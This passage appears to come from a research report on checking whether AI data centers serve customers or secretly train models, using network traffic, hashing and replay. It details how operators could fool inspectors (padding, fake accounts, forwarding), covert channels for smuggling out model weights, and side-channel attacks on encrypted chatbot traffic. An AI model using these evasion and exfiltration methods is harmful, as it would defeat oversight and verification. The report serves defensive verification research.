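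The site's border router joins the data center to the operator's wide-area network. An inspector there can count everything that enters or leaves, including traffic from the company's own facilities in other cities, which Cankaya and colleagues treat as part of the outside world. The operator has to give access to the router or allow a tap on its cables, and someone has to check the building for other cables. The data is still encrypted at this point.

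That encryption usually ends at a gateway inside the facility. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing taps just behind it, where requests and answers are readable, and recording only hashes (short fingerprints of the data). Some operators also encrypt traffic within the data center. In that case, the taps would capture encrypted data, and the operator would have to keep the keys so that a verification facility could decrypt it later. This option requires the most cooperation, because the operator must let new equipment into the path of a live service and store everything that passes through.

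| Place | What a verifier can learn | What stays hidden | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibers and ports | Maximum possible traffic | Actual traffic | Site access, permits or suppliers' records |
| Carriers' flow records | Addresses, bytes and duration | Content, and traffic on the operator's own fiber | Carriers |
| Border router | All bytes in each direction, packet sizes, timing | Content, and often the users | Operator |
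| Behind the gateway | Requests and answers, or their hashes | Data that travels by another route | Operator, continuously |

If the readings come from the operator's own equipment, the verifier also needs a reason to trust them. For counters between groups of chips, Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe a minimal option, where the verifier trusts the operator's word, and a stronger one, where secure hardware authenticates the readings cryptographically. Either way, the operator must attest that the counters cover every link and that nobody has altered the results. Coverage should be easier to check at a site's border, which has far fewer links than the interior.

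### When customers connect somewhere else

A border router can carry heavy customer traffic in which no individual customer is visible. Large services often accept connections close to their users, either at their own facilities or through a content network (a company that relays web traffic through servers in many cities). A gateway there ends the customer's encrypted connection, checks the account and chooses a data center with free chips. It then encrypts the request again and forwards it over the service's private backbone. The answer comes back the same way.

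At the data center, the request appears to come from the company's own gateway. Cankaya and colleagues write that such traffic typically uses mutual TLS, in which both machines prove their identity, or a proprietary internal protocol. A gateway can also send thousands of customers' requests over a few long-lived connections, so the number of connections may reflect how many gateways there are rather than how many users. To an inspector, this traffic can look like the backups, model updates or gradients that operators send between their own sites.

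Gateways need little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite Espresso, the system that manages Google's connections to other networks, in which one ordinary server processed 37 gigabits per second. At that rate, nine servers could forward the 40 GB per second in the highest serving estimate (own calculation), so an operator can put gateways almost anywhere. Cankaya and colleagues instead conclude from Espresso that work at this scale has to be spread over many machines. They expect to spread out parts of their own device too, perhaps with one unit per pod.

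The gateway may also belong to another company. Cloudflare, which runs a large content network, offers AI Gateway, which relays developers' requests to model providers. The provider's network then receives connections from Cloudflare instead of from the developers. Resellers that pool many users have a similar effect.

A verifier may therefore need measurements at both ends. Flow records near the gateway can show the customers but not which data center answered them, and a count at the data center's border can show only the volume of traffic. To connect the two, the operator would have to share its routing records, and the verifier would have to compare the times and amounts of data at each end. Without the operator's help, an honest site that serves millions of people may appear to have no users.

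### What an encrypted connection still shows

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the content of a message but barely changes its length:

encrypted size = original size + a small constant

Even when traffic is encrypted, an observer can still see how much data moves in each direction, how large the packets are, when they travel and which addresses exchange them.

Packet sizes could help distinguish streamed answers from gradients. If each token's record travels in its own packet, as Cankaya and colleagues assume for their worst case, each packet holds about 200 bytes. A bulk transfer, such as one of gradients, normally fills packets to the usual limit of 1,500 bytes. At 40 GB per second, streamed answers would need 200 million packets per second and a bulk transfer about 27 million (own calculation). Routers routinely count packets and bytes, so this comparison would be easy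 to make. But it fails if a gateway combines many customers' answers into full packets, or if the operator deliberately sends gradients in small packets.

Small packets also inflate the byte count. Internet and encryption headers add at least 62 bytes to each packet, which is 31% of a 200-byte record but about 4% of the data in a full packet (own calculation from standard header sizes). A verifier who divided the router's total by 200 would overestimate the number of tokens by nearly a third.

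### Recognizing language-model streams

Packet patterns can reveal more than traffic totals. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of a question to a chatbot. They took 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each of 28 commercial models, they recorded only the sizes of the encrypted pieces of each answer and the time between them. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions and tested them on wordings held back from training.

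The score is 100% if a classifier finds every target conversation without a false alarm, and about 50% if it guesses at random. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant one. Sizes alone usually worked nearly as well as sizes and timing together.

McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for those 17 models, an eavesdropper could catch 5% to 20% of target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. They advise a conservative reading, but their data cannot support this projection because a test with at most 11,716 unrelated questions cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught 20% of the targets would be wrong about five of every six conversations it flagged (own calculation).

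OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft added defenses against this attack between August and October 2025. Cloudflare had already fixed a related weakness after researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed how to read encrypted answers from the lengths of their tokens. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes OpenAI's defense as an extra field of random text of varying length, which Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, then adopted. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on Azure, padding of this kind lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure.

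These defenses also affect a verifier's calculations. Random padding raises the number of bytes per token. Sending fake packets between real ones typically doubles or triples traffic, so a provider that adopted this defense could appear to have suddenly gained customers.

Grouping tokens, by contrast, reduces the bytes sent per token. McDonald and Bar Or estimate that most of the services they tested sent one token at a time, but that Claude 3 Haiku sent about 6 per piece, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18 and Gemini 1.5 Flash about 55. In OpenAI's record format, groups of those sizes would take roughly 40, 16 and 8 bytes per token, compared with more than 200 for single tokens (own calculation). If a verifier can separate the pieces of a stream, counting them may estimate tokens better than counting bytes. Random padding doesn't change the number of pieces, and test requests can show how many tokens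 each piece holds.

In a newer benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified the model instead of the topic. They recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models on their own server, and their classifier picked the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a smaller comparison, accuracy was 94% using only bursts (runs of consecutive packets in the same direction) and 30% using only total volume and direction. Accuracy fell from 93% to about 70% when the researchers reworded the prompts.

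Neither experiment tested whether a stream could be identified as coming from a language model, or whether answers could be distinguished from gradients or backups. Both recorded traffic at the user's end, where each conversation is easy to isolate. At 400 tokens per answer, the 100,000-GPU site would complete about 500,000 answers per second (own calculation), many of them mixed on shared connections. The results therefore show that encrypted streams have recognizable patterns, but not that an inspector could find them at a busy border router.

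### Daily and weekly cycles

Human activity also produces a slower pattern, which remains visible despite encryption and the mixing of customers' traffic. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang et al., 2024) covers about ten million requests to OpenAI models on Azure, made over 213 days through a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat use rose during working hours and fell at night and on weekends. API requests from other software arrived in irregular, dense batches with no clear daily or weekly cycle, which suggests automation. These requests made up about 95% of the total (own calculation), so the provider's overall traffic may have shown little of the daily and weekly pattern in chat use.

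Larger services show a clearer cycle. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.5 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud and found that demand peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning, most of all for code completion. Nixon and colleagues found that weekly and daily cycles persisted through their year of requests even as the mix of models and customers changed. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found a low in demand between 6 and 8 a.m., a peak between 3 and 4 p.m. and a smaller plateau in the evening.

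A few customers can shape a site's whole traffic pattern. For one of Alibaba's models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. Xiang and colleagues traced many shifts in demand to such large clients, each of which may be an application with many users. If one of them moved its work to the night, the site's daily cycle could change even if the site served the same number of people.

The number of requests also varies from minute to minute. In an Azure trace lasting just under an hour, *JS²* (2026) counted an average of 152 requests per minute but 632 in the busiest minute. A two-hour trace from Alibaba was smoother, with an average of 359 and a peak of 488. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to most general models came in bursts, but that requests to reasoning models arrived more evenly.

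These short bursts would be hard to see at a very large site. If 500,000 independent requests arrived each second, chance alone would make the total per second vary by only about 0.14% (own calculation). Large clients could still cause visible jumps, but a smooth total would be no reason to suspect an operator.

Daily and weekly cycles in traffic are better evidence of human use than a predictable total. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) examined week-long traces of coding and conversation on Azure, which show these cycles. It also found that demand in one 15-minute period had a correlation above 0.994 with demand in the next, but a training run that exchanges gradients on a fixed schedule would be predictable too.

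All these traces record requests rather than network traffic. The number of bytes may not follow the number of requests exactly, because prompt and answer lengths change during the day. For one Alibaba model, prompts were 13% longer in the afternoon than at midnight, while answers were 18% shorter. Ingress and egress at the same site can therefore follow somewhat different cycles.

### How far automation flattens the cycle

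Autonomous agents can work while their users sleep, so their growth should make traffic more even over the day. The best evidence comes from *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 11.7 million requests over two weeks on an agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. Automated triggers started 35.8% of the tasks, and these were spread more evenly over the day than the tasks that users started. Many recurred at intervals of 30 minutes or less.

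Overall, requests still followed a strong daily cycle, falling on weekday nights to 17.6% of their daytime level. Agents working at a constant rate could therefore account for at most 17.6% of daytime requests, even if they sent every nighttime request (own calculation). Automated tasks also tended to have shorter prompts, with a median of about 27,000 tokens compared with 52,000 for tasks started by users.

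The older Azure traces contain little information about agents that work through a task in many steps. Zhu and colleagues point out that Azure's "coding" trace resembles code completion, in which a model suggests the next few lines, more than it does agent work.

Batch jobs could flatten the cycle much more. Suppose a site's other traffic falls at night to 17.6% of its daytime level, and the operator adds a constant flow of batch work equal to that daytime traffic. Total traffic would fall only to 59% of its daytime level (own calculation). But customers don't always run batch jobs at night. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reports concentrated weekday peaks that suggest batch and workflow calls add to the busiest hours. A strong daily cycle is therefore modest evidence of human customers, but a weak one is compatible with an honest service that mostly handles automated work.

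The agent platform also shows that network traffic and chip activity can diverge. Requests fell by more than 80% at night, but GPU power stayed at 80% of its daytime level and utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Requests per unit of GPU utilization were about a fifth of the daytime level (own calculation). The comparison is rough because the GPU readings covered the whole cluster, while the requests were a sample. A GPU can also register as busy while handling only a few requests. But an inspector who expected traffic and GPU activity to fall together could easily mistake a normal nighttime drop in requests for a sign of hidden training.

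### Metering that protects model weights

Some developers already limit outgoing traffic to protect their model weights. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a limit makes them slower to steal and the theft easier to notice. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that such limits are part of ASL-3, a set of safeguards Anthropic applies to models it considers more dangerous. Noction recommends setting ordinary monitoring tools to raise an alert when servers that store models send large amounts of data to unapproved addresses.

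This suggests that an operator can count and restrict outgoing data without shutting down a commercial service. It does not show that an outsider could rely on the counts, because a company hiding a training run may want them to be wrong, whereas one protecting its weights needs them to be accurate. A verifier checking a claim to serve customers would also be looking for too little outgoing traffic, rather than the excess that concerns a security team.

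Security precautions may even weaken the traffic test. At 40 GB per second, a site takes 34 seconds to send out as much data as a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 stored at two bytes per weight. At 0.4 GB per second, that takes 56 minutes (own calculation). A tight egress limit therefore slows the theft of weights, and it is easier to work within if answers are compact. This gives a careful developer a reason to reduce the traffic that would show it was serving customers.

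### What flow records reveal about users

Collecting flow records reduces the privacy of customers, who have not agreed to an inspection. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that IP addresses identify internet users, and that packet timing, size and direction remain visible to everyone who handles the traffic, from the owner of a Wi-Fi network to a government monitoring undersea cables. A flow record can show who used an AI service, when and for how long, even if it contains none of the conversation. Packet-level records may also reveal the topic. Microsoft warns that oppressive governments could use such data to find people who ask about protests, banned material, elections or journalism.

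A verifier can reduce this risk by collecting only hourly totals in each direction. These are enough to estimate volume and see a daily cycle, and they contain no customer addresses. They also reveal much less about each conversation. When Pouryousef and colleagues tried to sort prompts into six categories, they were right 67% of the time using all the features of the encrypted answers and 37% using volume, compared with 17% for guessing. Totals that combine thousands of customers should reveal far less still.

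But totals discard the packet patterns that could help distinguish streamed answers from gradients. As a compromise, the measuring device could report the distribution of packet sizes across a whole link and then delete the records of individual connections. Measuring on the data center's side of a remote gateway would also protect users, because their addresses do not appear there, but then the verifier could not confirm that the users exist.

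Operators may object even to disclosing totals. Zheng and colleagues withheld the exact size of their platform and its total workload as confidential, and a verifier would need both to compare traffic with capacity. An agreement would therefore have to restrict who can see the totals, or have a trusted device compare them and report only the result.

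## How proxies, resellers and fake clients distort the signal

Even with complete traffic records, a verifier could not tell how many people use a service or whether its customers are independent of the operator. Resellers and company gateways combine many users into one customer for ordinary commercial reasons, and some customers spread their use across thousands of accounts to hide from the provider. Both happen without the data center operator's help. An operator that wants to hide training can also create fake customers.

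### Many users behind one customer

A single reseller can be very large. OpenRouter (2026) reported in May that its volume had grown from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens a week in six months. Miller gives a figure of 25 trillion a day for November, which would be another sevenfold increase. A provider that takes requests from OpenRouter may be serving a great many developers, but at its border router their traffic appears to come from one customer.

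That customer can also suddenly stop sending traffic. The provider Phala got most of its traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, from OpenRouter until November 11, but none after a security incident. At 15 input tokens per output token and 200 bytes per streamed token, Phala would have lost 6 to 11 MB per second of egress (own calculation). From that drop, an inspector could reasonably conclude that some of Phala's chips had become free, but not that Phala had stopped serving in order to train a model.

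Other resellers work without the providers' permission. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a market that sells access to US models, mainly to customers in China. Merchants supply accounts, and pools combine dozens or hundreds of them behind a single interface. Relays sell developers and small companies access to these pools. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) reports that about six tenants in a Beijing office building resell access for a living, forwarding each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

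Prices in this market are a poor guide to how much people use the models. Lenhard ranks 49 relays, and the cheapest has a median discount of 97.8% from the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

The provider sees the relay's address instead of the user's, as Qian (2026) points out in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. Singapore had the world's highest use of Anthropic's Claude models per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that some of these users were in mainland China. Relays can also make the daily cycle misleading. If a relay in California serves customers in Beijing, their afternoon peak arrives around midnight in California, and an inspector might mistake it for automated work.

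Most of the relays Lenhard examined run on one of two open-source programs. Many ordinary companies use the same programs to put their own accounts behind one gateway, so an inspector who sees only encrypted traffic would have trouble telling a relay from a corporate customer.

Relays can also increase the computing behind each byte. Qian notes that relays lose the provider's cache of earlier work when they keep switching accounts, so the chips have to process the same text again. For a long coding session, this could multiply the work of reading a prompt more than a hundredfold without changing the traffic. A verifier who assumed normal caching would then underestimate how much of the site's computing the traffic explains.

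Traffic at the relay's own site resembles that of an AI service, with requests coming in and answers going out, but the relay needs no AI chips. The same answer leaves the provider's site and then the relay's, so a verifier who added up egress across a country would count it twice.

### Many accounts behind one user

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Counting accounts would have suggested thousands of separate customers instead of three.

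Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The number of accounts can therefore overstate how many organizations are involved and understate how many people are.

In later campaigns, the number of accounts had little relation to the volume of traffic. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from just over 3,500 accounts.

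| Activity that Anthropic reported | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whole campaigns | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 25,000 | nearly 29 million | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July 2026 | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 in one day |

*The last column is this report's calculation.*

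The two Alibaba counts overlap, but the later one is five times as large. Either most of the exchanges in the later count took place after the first count, or Anthropic initially missed many of them. If a provider with full access to its own records can miss that many, an outside inspector has little chance of counting real users.

However, these campaigns hardly affect a site's total traffic. If each exchange produced 400 tokens at 200 bytes per token, the busiest day would have added 2.8 MB per second of egress, less than 0.01% of the 40 GB per second in the highest serving estimate (own calculation).

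An account may also belong to someone other than its user. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that criminals have run models on stolen credentials and left the victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass such identity checks for others.

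These distortions are a reason for a verifier not to rely on the number of users. Apart from caching effects, a token sent to a reseller or a fraudulent account takes about as much chip time as any other. Resold traffic therefore still supports the claim that a site serves outside customers and explains part of the site's capacity.

### What deliberate distortion costs

In these examples the provider's chips really did answer the requests, and the provider wanted to know who had sent them. An operator hiding a training run does not want to find out. Scher and Thiergart warn that under an international agreement there may be "effectively one customer", because the state behind an operator can divide a large job into many small ones that look harmless. Their warning is about counting chips, but a state could just as easily control thousands of customer accounts.

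To make a site with 100,000 GPUs look fully occupied with streamed chat, an operator would have to send out 40 GB per second, or 320 gigabits per second, which four ordinary 100-gigabit links can carry. This would cost $32,000 a month if internet capacity is priced at $0.10 a month per megabit per second, compared with $144 million a month for the GPU time at $2 per GPU-hour. At a retail cloud price of five cents per gigabyte, the traffic would cost $5.2 million a month, less than 4% of the cost of the GPU time (own calculation; all three prices are assumptions).

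An operator can easily fake traffic volume, but genuine answers are harder to fake because producing them uses chips that hidden training would need.

| Deception | Claims it undermines | Traffic | GPUs occupied | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless data | All three: some serving, mostly serving, no training | 40 GB/s out | None | $32,000 |
| Requests from the operator itself | Some serving and mostly serving, if these mean outside customers | 40 GB/s out, up to 12 GB/s in | 100,000 | $144 million |
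| Real requests answered elsewhere | All three, for the inspected site | 52 GB/s out, 12–52 GB/s in | None at the site, 100,000 elsewhere | About $144 million |
| Research disguised as customer use | Mostly serving, and no training if the agreement also restricts research | Same as ordinary service | Only those doing the research | Lost sales |

*Own calculation, at 200 bytes per output token, 15 input tokens per output token and four bytes per input token. The cost column uses the assumed prices above and includes only the main expense.*

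### Meaningless data

Router byte counts don't distinguish random padding from encrypted answers. Fewer than ten ordinary servers could send all 40 GB per second as padding while the accelerators were used for training. The operator would probably also want matching fake incoming requests, which would take equally few resources to generate.

A convincing response to a connection doesn't prove that a model is running. *InferD* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers use to observe attackers, which looks like an inference server from outside but runs no model. It is designed to fool attackers over the internet, which is easier than fooling an inspector who can visit the building.

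Disguising a site's power use is harder than faking its user traffic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes that an operator who reshapes its power use to avoid detection loses some training speed. One method requires larger batches, which make learning less efficient beyond a certain size. The study leaves out decoys that imitate training, because more evidence of training would not help an operator hide a training run. Decoy network traffic does help the operator because it imitates inference, the permitted activity, and the training run loses almost no speed.

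Padding works even better when the operator mixes it with genuine answers. If the verifier assumes 200 bytes per token and the operator pads each token to 400, half as many GPUs can produce the expected traffic, which frees the other 50,000 GPUs for training. Some honest services also send 400 bytes per token or pad their answers, so neither the size nor the padding proves wrongdoing.

Someone has to receive the 320 gigabits per second of traffic, and carriers' flow records may show that it goes to a few destinations with no obvious use for so much data. A verifier who could read the traffic behind the gateway would immediately recognize pure padding. If the padding surrounds real answers, the verifier can send test requests to find out how many bytes each token takes, but this fails if the operator treats the verifier's account differently.

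### Requests from the operator itself

An operator can also send real requests to its own model through accounts that appear to belong to customers. The model generates real answers, and the traffic has the right format, packet sizes and timing, even though no independent customer is involved.

This leaves the operator much less capacity for training. If it pads its traffic and leaves all 100,000 chips free, a cluster of H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 54 days, at the rate Heim and colleagues estimate. If half the chips are busy answering the operator's own requests, the run takes 108 days (own calculation), and with 95% busy it takes the three years calculated earlier. Requests from fake customers can therefore still support the claim that no large training run is taking place, provided that the verifier confirms how much computing the answers required.

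The operator would try to reduce that computing by running a smaller model than it declares or by reusing saved answers, which takes almost none. The verifier therefore has to check that the declared model produced each answer when the operator says it did.

Fake customers should also leave payment records. At an assumed price of $1 per million output tokens, this site's customers would owe about $17 million a day (own calculation). The operator could supply the money itself and get it back as revenue, so the net cost might be small, but banks and auditors would have records of the payments. A free service would have no such payments to record, but giving away so much computing would need an explanation.

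In its investigations, Anthropic linked accounts to one another through their IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, and it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. But Anthropic controlled the records and wanted to find the fakes. If the operator itself created the accounts, the verifier would need records from banks, carriers or the supposed customers. A few suspicious accounts would prove little, because honest operators regularly send requests to their own services to test them.

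### Real requests answered elsewhere

In this deception, the inspected site forwards real customers' requests to another site, which computes the answers. The inspected site passes those answers back and uses its own chips for training. Customer interviews, payment records and the quality of the answers would all look like evidence of an ordinary service.

Something close to this may already have happened. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their own customers' prompts to Claude and passing off the answers as theirs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Customers would have had the same difficulty noticing as an inspector would, though the alleged purpose was not to mislead inspectors.

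Qian cites an audit of 17 reseller proxies by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which found that many substituted one model for another. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with about 84% through Google's official service. The poor answers exposed that substitution, but quality would not drop if a proxy forwarded requests to another site running the declared model.

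Forwarding uses more bandwidth than direct service because every request and answer crosses the site's boundary twice. At 15 input tokens per output token, the inspected site receives 12 GB of prompts per second and must send the same 12 GB per second on to the site that does the work. The answers could come back as compact token codes at only 0.4 GB per second, and the inspected site could add the usual packaging and send its customers 40 GB per second (own calculation). An inspector who looked only at egress would see a very busy service, although another site does the work.

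The operator still needs enough chips to answer the requests. If the second site is under the same agreement, a verifier who inspects both will find that the same customers appear to occupy two sets of chips. Forwarding helps the operator mainly when the second site is secret, outside the agreement, or owned by another company. Disguising a very large service this way would be expensive, because renting the capacity might cost as much as using the operator's own chips.

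The most useful sign of a proxy is that its traffic with users matches its traffic with remote servers in timing. The site forwards each request shortly after receiving it, and each answer arrives from the remote servers shortly before the site sends it to the user. Company gateways produce the same pattern for legitimate reasons, so a match shows only that the computing may happen elsewhere. To find out whether the site's own chips handled a request, the verifier has to measure closer to those chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes taps that record random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator, and warns that taps farther away may be less useful because they capture less.

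### Research disguised as customer use

An operator's researchers can use the company's public service through a contractor, a partner or an account with no visible connection to the company. They might ask the model to write training software, design experiments, grade another model's answers or produce training data. The site still receives real requests, runs the declared model and sends back real answers.

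This deception costs the operator the least because the chips do work that the company wants done anyway. In the earlier example, 5,000 employees with ten coding agents each needed only 1,250 of the site's 100,000 GPUs. At $2 an hour, that is $1.8 million of GPU time a month (own calculation), and the company loses money only if it could have sold that time to someone else.

Lifland identifies the problem while discussing rules that would make a company wait before using a new model internally. To enforce such a rule, auditors would have to check that the models the company offers to outside customers aren't doing AI research that the company then uses, and that the company isn't using other companies' models for the same purpose.

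Even perfect proof of inference would not solve this. A verifier could record every request, confirm that the declared model produced every answer and account for every chip, and still not know who will use the answers or for what. Cankaya and colleagues designed their network device to keep an operator from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, but the results of disguised research leave the site openly as answers to a customer.

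During the distillation campaigns, Anthropic's chips were serving paying or supposedly paying customers while also helping other companies train models. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Others in the three campaigns concerned coding and tool use, which developers also want their own models to learn. At 400 tokens per answer, all 16 million exchanges would come to 6.4 billion output tokens, which the 100,000-GPU site could generate in 32 seconds (own calculation). Research can therefore be valuable enough for companies to create thousands of fake accounts and still generate far too little traffic to show up in the totals.

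The verifier can still rule out some uses. Reinforcement learning normally needs rollouts from the model being trained, whose weights keep changing. If every answer comes from a fixed, declared model, the site cannot be producing those rollouts for a different model. It could still grade that model's rollouts, write new tasks, or generate text for a later training run.

How much disguised research matters depends on what the agreement restricts. If it only caps the size of training runs, disguised research at a serving site may not break it, since none of the chips there are computing gradients. But Lifland argues that delaying training runs without slowing research would let improvements in methods build up unused, and that progress could jump when the runs resumed. Lifland therefore favors capping the share of computing that companies use for AI research, for example at 10%. Under that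 cap, a company with 100,000 GPUs could openly use 10,000 for research and disguise another 10,000 as customer service. Its research computing would double, and its external traffic could look the same as if real customers had used those chips.

Request content is an unreliable clue, because universities, startups and other customers also use AI models for AI research. Links between a customer and the operator, such as shared owners, payments, staff or code, would be stronger evidence. Timing can also help. Anthropic checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A verifier could look for similar connections between an apparent customer and the operator's own projects, but this would require individual account records, which are much more intrusive than hourly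 traffic totals.

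## Checking that the traffic comes from real inference

A router counts bytes the same way whether they are padding, answers to the operator's own accounts or answers to paying customers. To tell these apart, a verifier has to check what the bytes contain, which chips produced them and who requested them. Reading the traffic would expose customers' conversations and possibly trade secrets, so few operators would agree to it. But the verifier can't rely on records that the operator could rewrite before handing them over.

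### Fixing the record in advance

Cankaya and colleagues propose to solve this problem with hashes. Anyone who has a piece of data can compute its hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find other data with the same hash. Their gateway device would hash everything that enters or leaves the site and send the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. When the verifier later picks a hash, the operator has to produce the data that matches it and cannot substitute data invented after the fact.

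The device sits just behind the gateway, where the traffic is readable. It also removes places where an operator could hide a message. For example, a computer that opens an internet connection chooses a port number, and the choice between 5000 and 5001 can convey one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 MB a day. The device replaces such numbers with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

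### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The operator may fear that the verifier's hashing chip will secretly pass on customers' text, and the verifier may fear that the operator will alter the hashes. A processor that both sides trust would be hard to build. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing verification that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

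Their design relies on passive optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fiber so that both sides receive the same signal. The verifier's chip computes the hashes and sends them on a dedicated fiber. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so the operator can compute the same hashes and confirm that the fiber carries nothing else. The operator's equipment then controls when the hashes leave, which prevents the chip from signaling through delays. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment has not changed the hashes.

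The random numbers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them as a code. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of streamed answers from the 100,000-GPU site would need 1,260 PB of hard drives, costing about €22.5 million, or less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Storing the prompts as well, at 15 input tokens per output token, would bring the total to about €29 million (own calculation). The verifier would need up to 200 PB for the hashes, or 2 PB if each hash covered 100 packets (own calculation).

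Hashing many packets together also protects customers. If each hash covered one token in an otherwise predictable record, the verifier could identify the token by hashing the record with each of the about 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting about ten tokens in each record.

### Replaying a sample

To check the records, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator looks up the prompts and answers each hash covers and sends them to a verification facility, a separate cluster that the verifier trusts but whose contents the inspectors cannot read. The facility runs the prompts through the declared model, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. In one example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet holds one token, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the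 whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the facility has to replay both prompts.

The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier picks k records at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. The number of checks does not depend on the site's traffic volume. The 100,000-GPU site would produce 3,200 answers of 400 tokens in about 6 milliseconds, and one GPU could regenerate them in about 11 minutes, not counting the time to read the prompts (own calculation).

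An operator that wants to free half of its chips for training has to falsify far more than 0.1% of its records. If half of the records are padding, five checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one padded record (own calculation). Replay is therefore very effective against the easiest deception, in which the operator fills its links with meaningless data.

The formula assumes that the facility recognizes every false record and never rejects a genuine one. If it rejected one in 10,000 genuine records, a round of 3,200 checks would have a 27% chance of at least one false alarm (own calculation). A single failed replay should therefore lead to more checks before anyone makes an accusation.

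### When an honest replay gives a different answer

Models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability. The software derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a replay with the same seed should make the same choices. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study how to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights in its answers, and a key part of their proposal is that the verifier knows the seed. Without it, many different answers could be plausible.

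Even with the same seed, two honest runs can differ. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. That order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chips process together. Suppose a model gives "large" a 50.01% chance and "big" 49.99%, and the random number falls almost exactly on the border between them. A tiny rounding difference could change the word, and the rest of the answer might change as well.

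*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) checks the recorded answer against a trusted copy of the model one token at a time. For each token, the copy uses the original seed and the recorded text up to that point, so an early difference does not affect later comparisons. A mismatch is probably innocent if the copy nearly chose the recorded token, but suspicious if the copy would almost never have chosen it.

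*TOPLOC* compares the model's intermediate results instead, using a kind of hash that tolerates small differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, and it worked across several types of GPU.

Any tolerance for differences that arise without cheating also gives an operator room to hide messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. A site with 100,000 fully busy GPUs could therefore smuggle out 20 megabits per second, enough to export a 1 TB model in less than five days (own calculation from their estimate). They call this the largest remaining leak by far and hope to close it by making runs exactly repeatable. Runs are often already repeatable when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. The operator would have to log these settings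 along with the seeds, and the facility would have to use identical hardware or emulate it in software.

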